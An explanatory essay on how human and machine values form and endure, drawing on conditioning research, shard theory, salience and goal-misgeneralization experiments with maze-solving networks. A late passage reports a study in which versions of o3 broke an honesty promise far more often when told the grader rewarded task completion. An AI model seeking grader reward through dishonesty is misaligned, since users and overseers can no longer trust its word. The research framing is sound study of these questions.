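She may want her father's trust for its own sake almost from the start, in the sense that she can want it without thinking about hugs. The value of 1 is only a number and doesn't include a record of the hugs that produced it. But by "for its own sake" we usually mean something stronger, that she would still want his trust if it stopped leading to hugs, and the calculation gives no reason to expect that.

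The brain also seems to learn more than how valuable each cue is. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, review research suggesting that prediction errors contribute to learning that goes far beyond passing value from a reward to its cue. A child may well learn both that trust is good and that trust leads to hugs. She could then want trust as a means to hugs, and also be drawn to it directly.

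### Why the value should fade

Suppose the father stops giving hugs. The next time he trusts his daughter, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of trust falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25 the time after that. The value of honesty starts falling one round later. It stays at 0.9 the first time, because trust was still worth 1 when honesty led to it, and then falls to 0.675 and 0.45. After ten rounds without a hug, trust is worth about 0.001.

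A learned response fades when the reward stops, which psychologists call extinction. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food, then gradually stopped when the food no longer came. If human values work the same way, they should also fade when acting on them stops bringing rewards. Yet some people hand back extra change in a city they will never visit again, or lose a job because they won't sign a false report.

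A lower learning rate helps only a little. With α at 0.01, trust would take 69 rounds instead of one to lose half its value. But an adult has been honest thousands of times without getting a hug, so trust would still have lost almost all its value.

We can easily exaggerate the problem because we notice the values that lasted. Most adults no longer care about the gold stars they badly wanted at six, as the formula predicts. It is also hard to establish that a value has stopped bringing rewards. The woman who hands back her change may get a smile, or enjoy thinking of herself as honest. Still, many people seem to hold on to some values far longer than the formula predicts, and there are several possible explanations.

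### Occasional rewards

The rewards may never stop completely. If the father hugs his daughter every fifth time he trusts her, the value of trust rises to about 0.52 after each hug and falls to about 0.03 before the next. It averages 0.2, so occasional hugs keep the value above zero but much lower than before.

Since the 1930s, experimenters have found that animals rewarded only some of the time usually keep responding for longer after rewards end than animals rewarded every time. Much of the original learning also remains after a response fades. Pavlov found that a faded response could return after a rest. In 1979, Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles taught rats to fear a tone in one box, then let the fear fade in a different box. When the rats went back to the first box, they feared the tone again.

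So an adult's honesty may need less support than the formula suggests. If her honesty goes unrewarded for a few years in one office, she might learn mainly that it isn't rewarded in that office. New rewards can also replace old ones. The hugs end, but she finds that honesty brings her close friends and saves her from remembering what she told whom.

This probably explains much of ordinary honesty, which other people reward fairly often. It explains less well why someone would make a great sacrifice to keep a promise to a dead friend and tell nobody. It also makes the value depend on continuing rewards, which the stronger sense of "for its own sake" was supposed to exclude.

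### Functional autonomy

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adult motives can become independent of their origins. He describes a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. The man may now be a rich banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Similarly, a good workman feels he has to do a job properly even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it, and when shoddy building is common, his standards may cost him money. On Allport's view, the workman's need for wages explains how he acquired his standards, but not why he keeps them.

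These descriptions are convincing, but they don't explain how a motive becomes independent. Part of Allport's evidence came from an experiment that used collodion, a sticky liquid, to irritate rats' ears and make them scratch. Four weeks later, when no irritation was visible under a microscope, they still scratched far more than other rats. This is a good example of behaviour outlasting its cause, but scratching is not much like keeping high standards in a craft.

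In 1942 the psychologist David McClelland proposed that motives that seem functionally autonomous may have been learned under conditions that make their extinction very slow. If so, the sailor's longing would eventually disappear, though perhaps not within his lifetime. We can't tell from stories about sailors whether a motive never fades or takes eighty years to fade, but the difference hardly matters for predicting what a person will do.

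### Habit

People also keep doing things because they have done them often. *Neuroimaging studies of the striatum in cognition Part I* describes three stages proposed by the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson. An animal first learns that an action leads to an outcome, and then learns how much the outcome is worth. After many repetitions, the situation triggers the action directly, whatever the outcome is worth.

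To test whether an action has become a habit, experimenters make its outcome unpleasant and see whether the animal keeps doing it. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then paired the sugar with illness. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* reports a related change in the brain, in which blocking dopamine receptors in a region that links actions to outcomes disrupted animals' cocaine seeking early in training but had no effect after extended training.

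People, too, sometimes respond for outcomes that have lost their value. In *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, participants who were better at holding back such responses had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. But creating new habits in people by giving them more practice has been surprisingly hard. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to do this.

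Habit explains repeated behaviour better than it explains values. A man who says "I'm fine" out of habit says it even when he is ill. An honest woman who realises that her silence has misled a colleague corrects him, even if she has never been in that position. She is pursuing an outcome, and a stored response to a familiar situation wouldn't produce her correction.

Habit can still help a value survive. Someone who tells the truth out of habit stays honest even when she isn't thinking about honesty, so she keeps receiving whatever rewards honesty brings.

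### Planning around a goal

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people alternate between two states. While choosing a goal, they weigh its costs and benefits carefully. Once they have committed to one, they mainly value progress towards it. This could explain why a student halfway through an essay at midnight wants to finish it, even though she wouldn't have chosen to start one at that hour. It explains persistence over hours or months better than persistence over decades, because people eventually have to choose again.

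Over longer periods, people can protect their values by choosing where to live and work. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes someone who turns down a place at a top law school. A lawyer's salary would serve most of her other aims, but she expects the environment to reward the selfishness she dislikes in herself, and she worries that she would become more selfish there.

The honest woman can do the same. If her firm pays bonuses to staff who mislead customers, she may leave before she gets used to the practice, and look for colleagues who respect honesty. Honesty then continues to bring her approval, so the value helps to produce the rewards that maintain it. Occasional reward is therefore a stronger explanation than it first appears, because the rewards needn't come by luck.

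But she can protect her honesty only if she notices the danger and can afford to leave. People often fail to notice gradual changes in themselves, and many can't choose their employer.

### Reflection on one's own values

Suppose someone offers the honest woman a pill that would make her indifferent to honesty and a much better saleswoman. She judges the offer by what she already values, as Turner's robot with the reward button does, so she thinks of the customers she would cheat and refuses.

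Finding out where her honesty came from needn't change this. If a psychologist convinced her that it began with hugs, she would still care about her customers, and that origin would give her no reason to cheat them. But reflection can also lead people to reject a value. A man who values fairness may decide that he would rather not despise foreigners when he realises that he does so because it once pleased his father.

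Udell describes moral reflection as a kind of bargaining, in which a person looks for a general rule that satisfies each of her values in the situations where that value matters. This leaves open what the rule implies in other situations. The account plausibly describes how philosophers test theories against their intuitions about particular cases, and it may explain why a theory that fits every familiar case can have bizarre implications in an unfamiliar one.

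Wanting, on reflection, to keep a value doesn't guarantee that one will keep it. A husband may sincerely want to go on loving his wife and still find that he loves her less each year. In the formula, the value of trust falls after every disappointment, whether or not the girl approves of the change. She can respond by seeking out people who appreciate her, or by making promises that would be embarrassing to break. So reflection probably preserves values mostly by changing what people do, and therefore which rewards they get.

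### Shard theory

Two detailed accounts combine several of these explanations in different ways. Alex Turner and fellow alignment researcher Quintin Pope proposed the first in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They treat a value as a set of influences on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, and call such a set a shard. A woman's honesty shard may be active when a friend asks for her opinion and inactive when she plays poker.

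Udell explains how a shard could form. A baby is born with reinforcement circuits, but its neocortex, the outer part of the brain, starts out more or less random. Eventually the baby happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers the circuits, which strengthen whatever the brain was doing just before. The circuits are crude, and might strengthen all the brain activity from the last 30 seconds except what had already been going on before then.

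Getting a lollipop might strengthen a tendency to reach for red discs. If crying brings a lollipop within reach, the tendency to cry also gets stronger, and the two tendencies join into a longer sequence. Random twitches also get strengthened by accident, but they seldom lead to another lollipop, so they don't develop much further. Over many years, the surviving tendencies combine into shards that can plan.

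Because the circuits are so crude, a child should come to value many things that went along with reward. Udell thinks the shards then compete and cooperate. For example, a man may alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. His other values keep him away from alcohol, but when somebody puts a drink in front of him, his desire for alcohol activates and takes over.

The theory fits the finding that extinction depends on context. If honesty with friends and honesty at work are partly separate influences, a dishonest workplace may weaken honesty at work without affecting honesty with friends. The theory also fits the fact that someone can be scrupulous with friends and cheat on taxes. But a theory that allows a separate influence for every context can fit almost any inconsistency after the fact. It would be more convincing if it predicted in advance which values a particular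 history of rewards would produce. Udell names this as the goal of the research programme and says it will probably fail.

Udell also points out that adults are better than children at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new reward or punishment. If crude inborn circuits decide what gets strengthened, it is unclear why greater understanding should improve the process.

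### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives the inborn part of the brain a larger and more lasting role. In *Two subsystems*, part of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains instructions that evolution built in.

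Some of these instructions control the body directly, for example by causing goosebumps in the cold. Others send reward signals to the learning part. When the body is short of food, the steering part produces hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in roughly similar ways, but the squirrel's steering part rewards burying nuts.

Byrnes argues that the steering part needs its own simple senses. A mouse seems to have an inborn circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes it run. Evolution couldn't have connected the running circuit to the mouse's learned concept of a bird, because the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent birds.

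Similarly, the girl's steering part can't reward her for honesty as such, because the steering part has no access to concepts such as honesty, debt, popularity or school grades. It can respond to something it detects, perhaps the warmth and pressure of a hug. Her learning part then learns that honesty leads to hugs, and the thought of being honest becomes attractive. Byrnes says that explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, come from a complicated interaction between inborn drives and learned concepts.

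Both accounts combine crude inborn rewards with a cortex that learns nearly everything else. They differ on what happens after a value forms. Udell's account focuses on the learned values, which bargain with one another and lead the person to avoid experiences that would change those values. In Byrnes's account, the steering part of the brain keeps influencing how attractive a thought is, so a change in the body can quickly change what a person wants.

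A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge supports this part of Byrnes's account. Rats received a squirt of extremely salty water whenever a particular lever appeared, and they learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed towards it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted the salt while craving it. If the lever's value had depended only on past rewards, they should have kept avoiding it.

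If trust is like the salt lever, its appeal may depend partly on a continuing need for affection. The woman no longer needs hugs from her father, but the inborn drives that first supported her honesty would still be active, which would help explain why it hasn't faded. Her honesty would then be less independent of those drives than Allport thought.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis. Its writer had proposed a similar idea in 2016, that evolution equipped the brain with many specific standards for training different parts of the cortex. The 2026 post *social agency* doubts that human reflexes develop into rules of thumb and then into general planning, an idea it attributes to shard theorists and, more tentatively, to Byrnes. It discusses Byrnes's example of a person who plans to order a slice of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish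 cake.

If the criticism is right, it weakens the explanation of how a baby who reaches for lollipops becomes an adult who turns down law school. It is less of a problem for the claim that reward makes some outcomes attractive, because people could still use that attraction to choose between plans even if their ability to plan had a different origin.

### Experiments in which goals act as rewards

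So far, trust has gained its value from the bottom up, through repeated pairing with a hug. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares shard theory with research on learning and argues that the theory neglects top-down influences. People can decide that something counts as success, or be told that it does, and start valuing it at once. A child who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses is pleased to get three crosses in a row, even though crosses on her homework mean mistakes.

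McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) studied this with abstract computer-generated patterns in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, later published as *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*. People saw each pattern once and had no earlier reason to like it, but when a pattern was their current goal, they could use it to learn which actions were correct. Reaching the goal also produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine, and the study found evidence that prefrontal cortex activity may help shape those signals. Brain scans measure blood flow, not dopamine itself, so they can't show that the underlying signal was the same as the one food produces.

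Goals can even reverse the usual effects of reward. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick sometimes the best and sometimes the worst of several options. How well an option fitted the task influenced choices and brain activity more than how rewarding it was. The researchers still found separate signals of expected reward, so the goal had not simply replaced reward.

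In *When 0 is good* (2025), Pan, Molinaro and Collins asked people to aim for zero points. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each image in a set of two or six. The correct key gave +1 on some blocks and +0 on others, where participants had been told to treat +0 as their goal. The 90 people in the final analysis were right 83% of the time when aiming for 1 and 77% when aiming for 0. The gap narrowed with practice, so people could treat zero as success, but it took extra effort.

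The results also suggest that people may not have learned from reward at all. With six images, they tended to repeat their mistakes, which someone learning from reward should do less and less. A model that combined short-term memory with a habit-like process fitted their choices better than one that combined memory with reward learning. The habit-like process strengthens a response whether or not it succeeds. People who seem to be learning from a goal may therefore partly be remembering the right answer and getting used to giving it.

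### How a temporary goal might last

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, proposed that people first hold a goal in working memory, which has little room, and compare each outcome with it. If people pursue the same goals repeatedly and those goals have something in common, they can replace them with a simple rule, such as "purple is good". With practice, the rule moves into long-term memory, and they can apply it with little effort.

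Participants had to learn which key went with each of six images. In some blocks they received points for correct answers, and in others they saw a pattern labelled as the goal. In the first experiment, 54 people learned better from points than from patterns, even when there was only one goal pattern to remember. Their performance got steadily worse as the number of goal patterns rose from one to four, although only one mattered on any trial.

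A second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of goal images the same but changed how they were related. In some blocks, a single feature distinguished all the goals, such as every goal shape being filled in. In other blocks, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned better when a single feature was enough. When the same images returned later, they also recognised the goals faster, in about 0.32 seconds instead of 0.42.

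In another experiment, the goal patterns stayed the same throughout. At first people learned less well from them than from points, but eventually they learned about as well from both. People started out indifferent between goal and non-goal patterns, but gradually came to like the goal patterns a little more, though they had pursued them only because an experimenter told them to.

This suggests another reason why a learned goal might not fade. In the original example, trust was valuable because a hug followed, so its value fell when the hugs ended. If reaching the goal itself produces a reward signal, the goal's value doesn't depend on a later reward. Suppose the girl comes to treat trust as success, and this gives her 1 unit of reward whenever someone trusts her. Honesty then leads to an immediate reward of 1, and its value stays near 1 even if she never gets another hug. In the formula,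 trust now contributes to r as well as V(next). Schroeder's theory of desire needs a change of this kind to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what merely predicts reward.

The experiments don't show that such a change can last for decades. The goals were arbitrary, the participants were students, and nobody checked whether they still liked the patterns a year later. Students have also spent years earning praise for following instructions and getting answers right, so doing the task correctly may already have been a secondary reinforcer, and the patterns may have gained their value by being associated with it. If so, a goal can acquire value within seconds, but only because an earlier, slower process made success itself rewarding.

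Molinaro and Collins connect their results with "value capture", in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. A student who wants to understand history may find marks easier to recognise than understanding, and after some years she may care mainly about marks. The researchers have not yet tested whether simplifying a goal leads people to value the wrong things in new situations.

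## Why some concepts become goals and others do not

A student can be aware of both history and marks for years and end up caring more about marks. Her best essays showed understanding and earned high marks, so praise accompanied both. Praise alone can't explain why she came to prefer marks. Kokotajlo's answer is salience, or how readily she noticed each.

### Many goals fit the same rewards

When a girl admits to breaking a vase and her father hugs her, she has told the truth, pleased him, looked sorry, and owned up before he found the pieces. If every hug she has had for owning up followed all four, the hugs are equally good evidence for valuing any of them. Some of the four happen without the others only in new situations, such as when the truth would upset her father or when he would never find out.

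More hugs of the same kind wouldn't single out one goal, because they would fit all four. Every hug of her childhood also fits stranger goals, such as telling the truth until the age of thirty and then lying. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Children don't seem to learn the rule about turning thirty, so they must already favor some of the goals that fit their experience over others. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias.

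Kokotajlo gives the example of a small neural network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right. The network might have learned to get the cheese, to go to the top right and then get the cheese, or to get cheese in the top right and avoid it elsewhere. All three goals produce the same behaviour in training, and the network learned something like the second. Kokotajlo concludes that the network's inductive bias made "go to the top right" easy to learn, but he admits that predicting such things in advance is "more an art than a science (if even that)".

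### Salience in the Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for conditioning, the kind of learning that Pavlov studied in his dogs. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = s(R − V_total)

Here s is the cue's salience, a number between 0 and 1, and R is the size of the reward. V_total adds up the strengths of all the cues present, which gives the reward the animal expected. The bracket is therefore the part of the reward that the cues don't yet explain. (The full rule has another factor for the reward itself, which we can set to 1.)

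Suppose a bright light and a faint hum always come together before a reward of 1. The light has a salience of 0.4 and the hum 0.1. Neither predicts anything on the first trial, so the light's strength rises to 0.4 and the hum's to 0.1. Together they predict 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5, and on the second trial their strengths rise to 0.6 and 0.15. The error halves on each trial, and the strengths approach 0.8 and 0.2. The light ends up four times as strong as the hum, even though both cues predict the reward perfectly.

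Psychologists call this overshadowing. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* describes the usual experiment, in which an animal gets a tone and a flash together before a foot shock and afterwards often reacts more strongly to one of them. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in one season, a distinctive smell. The smell is easier to perceive, so the squirrel learns to follow it. When the season ends, the squirrel no longer recognises the tree as a source of food.

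Earlier learning can also keep a cue weak. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise preceded a shock, then added a light to the noise. These rats learned little about the light, whereas rats trained with both from the start learned to fear it. This effect is called blocking, and *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* describes it as a key example of competition between cues. The rule explains it easily, as *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* points out, because the noise already predicts the shock, so little prediction error remains to drive learning about the light. But blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported fifteen failed attempts to produce it.

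According to the rule, the same two cues can end up with very different strengths depending on their history:

| Before the light and hum came together | Light (salience 0.4) | Hum (salience 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither had preceded the reward | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The hum alone had preceded it ten times | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Each alone had come to predict it fully | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the last case, the two cues together predict a reward of 2 but only 1 arrives, so the error is negative and both cues lose strength. The light loses more because salience speeds up losses as well as gains. Rescorla did find that rewarding two well-learned cues together weakened the response to each, as *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* reports.

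If pleasing her father has a salience of 0.4 for the girl and honesty has a salience of 0.1, pleasing him ends up with four-fifths of the value. These numbers are invented, and the rule only illustrates Kokotajlo's proposal. Rescorla and Wagner were explaining what animals learn to expect, and a cue that predicts reward is not yet a goal. A farmer learns that dark clouds bring rain without trying to make clouds. The rule also starts with a fixed list of cues, whereas a child must form the concept of honesty before it can gain any strength.

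### The cheese and the corner

Neural networks are easier to test than children, because an experimenter can control every reward they get. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still moved through the mazes competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

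In another version, the researchers placed the cheese at varying positions within a region around the corner during training. The larger the region, the better the network became at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the cheese still predicted the reward perfectly while the corner had become unreliable.

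They also tested a case in which position couldn't help. They rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line first, it chose the gem 89% of the time. So this network had learned more about colour than shape.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies are often easier to learn because they use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. In one game, a network earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys and learned to collect keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

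Another of their results shows why something with a high value needn't be a goal. They used a network trained on the game CoinRun, in which one part estimated value and another chose actions. During training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, and the value estimates were highest for positions next to the end wall. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the part that chose actions kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 tests.

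The network may also not have a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which Alex Turner co-wrote, found that the same network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. A prediction from three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it, so seeing cheese nearby seems to have activated the network's pursuit of it, which fits shard theory.

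*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test in simplified mazes of five by five squares and traced the preference for colour to one colour channel of the image. It also found that retraining a network in the same way from a different random start could change its preference.

### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

If the cheese is sometimes away from the corner, the Rescorla–Wagner rule implies that the corner will eventually lose all its strength, however rare these exceptions are, because every visit to an empty corner produces a negative error. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that real training can stop before this happens. Suppose the most a learner can earn in any maze is 1, and the corner is the wrong place in 1% of mazes. A learner that always goes to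 the corner then earns, on average, at most 0.01 less than the best possible score, so training that stops at a nearly optimal score can produce this learner.

They then varied the share of training mazes with the cheese outside the corner from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Networks kept going to the corner until that share reached about 10%. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and networks learned to pursue the cheese when the two were apart in only about 1% of mazes. The tasks differed in other ways too, but these networks seem to learn the corner more readily than the dish as a proxy. The share of exceptions needed to stop a learner from pursuing a proxy is a rough measure of how strongly it favours that proxy.

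The kind of exception also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin in CoinRun could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the network later found coins anywhere in the level, even though it had never seen one in the first four-fifths. Slight variation in the coin's position was enough for the network to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

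*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose goal changed during training from reaching the top left corner of a maze to reaching the cheese. The cheese was in that corner in about a third of the mazes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the network moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed firmly for the corner region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change its performance rose sharply, and so did its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is, roughly, low when many slightly different settings of the network would do about equally well. The researchers' theory had predicted that simple, inaccurate behaviour would come before complex, accurate behaviour. If training had ended during the second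 stage, the network would have kept the corner as its goal.

The most detailed evidence comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 networks to find objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve learned to find one object, and 96 learned to find one and then another. They then offered each network every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all, 100 times each. The training had never required a choice between two objects, but the networks chose consistently. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the clear-cut choices among the remaining pairs.

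A network that had learned to find a red cross later preferred crosses to red things, while one that had learned to find a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Crosses were the most salient feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow line. Knowing which features are salient to one learner may therefore be useless for predicting what another will pick up.

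Networks also kept preferences from earlier goals. Those that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. If the first object was a red diamond and the second a red cross, the network's preference for red grew even stronger, and its preference for crosses was much weaker than if it had started with the red cross. This resembles blocking, since the preference for red already led the network to the cross and left it little to learn about the shape.

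Researchers can separate two goals in a language model by changing what the model believes. A model in training may come to aim at what its developers want or at what the grader (the program that scores its answers) rewards, and the two usually agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. Then they gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

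A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it had read about the grader as training went on. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break its promise much less often than it had before reading them. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had made honesty more salient to it, even where the documents said that the grader rewarded something else.

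### What makes a concept salient to people

Loud and bright things are salient to both people and rats, but honesty is neither loud nor bright. Psychologists have found several other influences on what people and animals readily learn about.

Evolution prepares animals to connect some things more easily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water and set off a light and a clicking noise whenever a rat drank. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. The simple form of the rule gives each cue a single salience, so it can't explain why the flavour was the stronger cue for illness but the weaker one for shock.

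Martin Seligman argued in 1970 that evolution prepares animals to learn certain connections quickly. The connections differ between species. Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail blue, sour water and then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water, while the quail avoided blue water most strongly. Monkeys seem prepared to learn to fear snakes. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys edited videos in which other monkeys appeared terrified of either toy snakes or flowers. The monkeys that watched learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers.

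People have more chances to learn about things they meet often, but this helps only if something follows from them. For example, a child can hear about the weather every day without coming to care about air pressure. If an animal meets a cue many times and nothing happens, it later learns more slowly that the cue predicts something. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* notes that this can put the cue at a disadvantage against others, much as overshadowing does.

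A word can group things that look nothing alike. Returning a purse doesn't look like admitting to a broken vase, but a child who knows the word "honest" can learn about both at once. In 2007 Gary Lupyan and colleagues had people learn which imaginary aliens to approach and which to avoid. Those who also got a nonsense name for each kind learned faster, although the names added no information they couldn't already work out.

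Learning words can also change what children notice in general. In a study published in 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues spent weeks teaching toddlers names for objects of the same shape. The toddlers began to pay more attention to shape when they heard the name of a new object, and they learned new words faster outside the laboratory. What a person finds salient therefore depends partly on earlier learning.

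Adults direct children's attention too. In 2008 Jennifer Yoon, Mark Johnson and Gergely Csibra showed nine-month-old babies an adult who either pointed out an object to them or merely reached for it. The babies were more likely to notice if the object had been replaced when the adult had pointed to it, and more likely to notice if it had moved when the adult had reached for it. What they learned depended on what the adult seemed to be showing them.

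Older people also learn more easily about the kinds of features they have reason to think matter. Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, asked people to predict outcomes from colours and symbols, and found less overshadowing when a cue's category was relevant. A father who says "thank you for telling the truth" similarly tells his daughter which of the four things she did earned the hug. If he says nothing, she may learn mainly that it is good to please him.

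### Gene copies, the reward signal and reputation

Gene copies have almost no salience, because no sense organ detects them and the concept is new. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cue with a salience of 0 gains nothing from reward, however closely the two go together. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that it is much harder to evolve a mind that represents "passing on my genes" than one that cares about bodily damage, sex or power. It adds that proxies with faster feedback have an advantage. But low salience can't explain why most people also lack an overriding wish for many grandchildren, whom they can see and talk about.

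The reward signal is a better test of the theory because it correlates with reinforcement more closely than any food or friend could. If correlation decided what people want, they would want the signal most. But children can't sense the signal as such, and by the time a student reads about dopamine, she already expects reward from meals, friends and music. Even if the concept of a reward signal is vivid to her, it predicts no reward that these don't, so blocking would keep its association with reward weak.

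*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours thinking about reward. In the model, such thinking can be very rare at first and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. But a thought has to occur at least occasionally before anything can strengthen it, and children never think about their reward signals, so even the extreme variety of human lives would not make them reward-seekers. They do think about what would be fun, and many people deliberately pursue pleasure. The versions of o3 differ from children because they had already been trained on text about rewards.

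Reputation is salient in nearly every way. A child sees approval in faces and hears it in voices many times a day, within seconds of doing something. She has dozens of words for it, and adults ask her what people will think. It is therefore unsurprising that people care what others think of them.

Approval is present nearly every time a child gets a reward for anything else. If it is also much more salient than honesty, it should overshadow honesty, and most children should grow up wanting only to seem honest. Some people clearly do. To explain the others, we have to suppose that their parents made honesty stand out by naming it, or that they often encountered honesty and approval separately. A girl who gets a hug for a truth her father didn't want to hear is like a network that finds the cheese away from its usual corner of the maze. The maze experiments suggest that such cases needn't be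 very common, though nobody knows what the experiments' 1% or 10% would correspond to in a childhood.

### Whether "salient" explains anything

A sceptic can reply that salience explains nothing, because people use the word only after they know the result. They would call either the corner or the cheese salient, depending on which one the network went to. Similarly, they infer that reputation is salient from the fact that people care about it. The experiments on colour and shape strengthen this objection, since either result would have been easy to explain afterwards. The same objection applies to simplicity, which researchers often use to explain why a network learned one goal instead of another.

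The charge is fair when "salience" is only a name for whatever a learner picked up. The answer is to measure salience one way and use it to predict something else. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* did this with mice. The researchers found sounds that were equally loud and equally easy for mice to detect but set off different amounts of activity in the auditory cortex. The amount of activity matched the salience each sound had to have in a learning model to explain how fast the mice learned. The researchers then used light to create patterns of activity directly in the cortex, and the larger patterns overshadowed the smaller ones. So at least for simple signals, researchers can measure salience without waiting to see what the animal learns.

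Brown and Young did something similar with networks. They built a model that resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule and has 57 parameters. Most of these describe how salient each feature is and how far learning about one feature carries over to another. They fitted the parameters using only networks that had learned to find one object, then used the model to predict the choices of networks that had learned to find two in a row. Its error was about half that of treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last object did clearly worse, but one that left out the order of the two objects did nearly as well as the full model.

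This is real prediction, and it answers the objection for coloured shapes in small mazes. But Brown and Young had to train some networks of the same kind first, so their work doesn't show how to predict what will be salient to a new kind of learner. The local learning coefficient might eventually help, because it measures complexity without referring to salience. Elliott and colleagues have calculated it for networks as they learned, but haven't yet used it to predict which of two equally rewarding goals a new network would adopt.

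The charge still holds for human values, because nobody has measured the salience of honesty or reputation and then predicted who will come to care about them. Researchers could compare how quickly children learn to sort stories by whether someone told the truth and by whether an adult was pleased, but children who already value honesty might sort by it faster for that reason. A better experiment would use two invented rules for a game. Researchers would teach a randomly chosen half of the children a word for one rule, to make it more salient, and praise all the children for moves that follow both. Later, the children would play with no adult watching, in situations where the rules conflict. If those who had learned the word were no more likely to follow the rule it named, that would count against salience as an explanation of what people come to value.

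## What is inborn in human values and what is learned

A father's hugs can't teach a girl to value honesty unless she already likes being hugged. Some part of human values must therefore be inborn, and the dispute is about how much. People might be born liking only a few simple things, such as sweetness and warmth, and learn to value everything else. Or they might have evolved to care about their families and resent cheats, much as they evolved to see.

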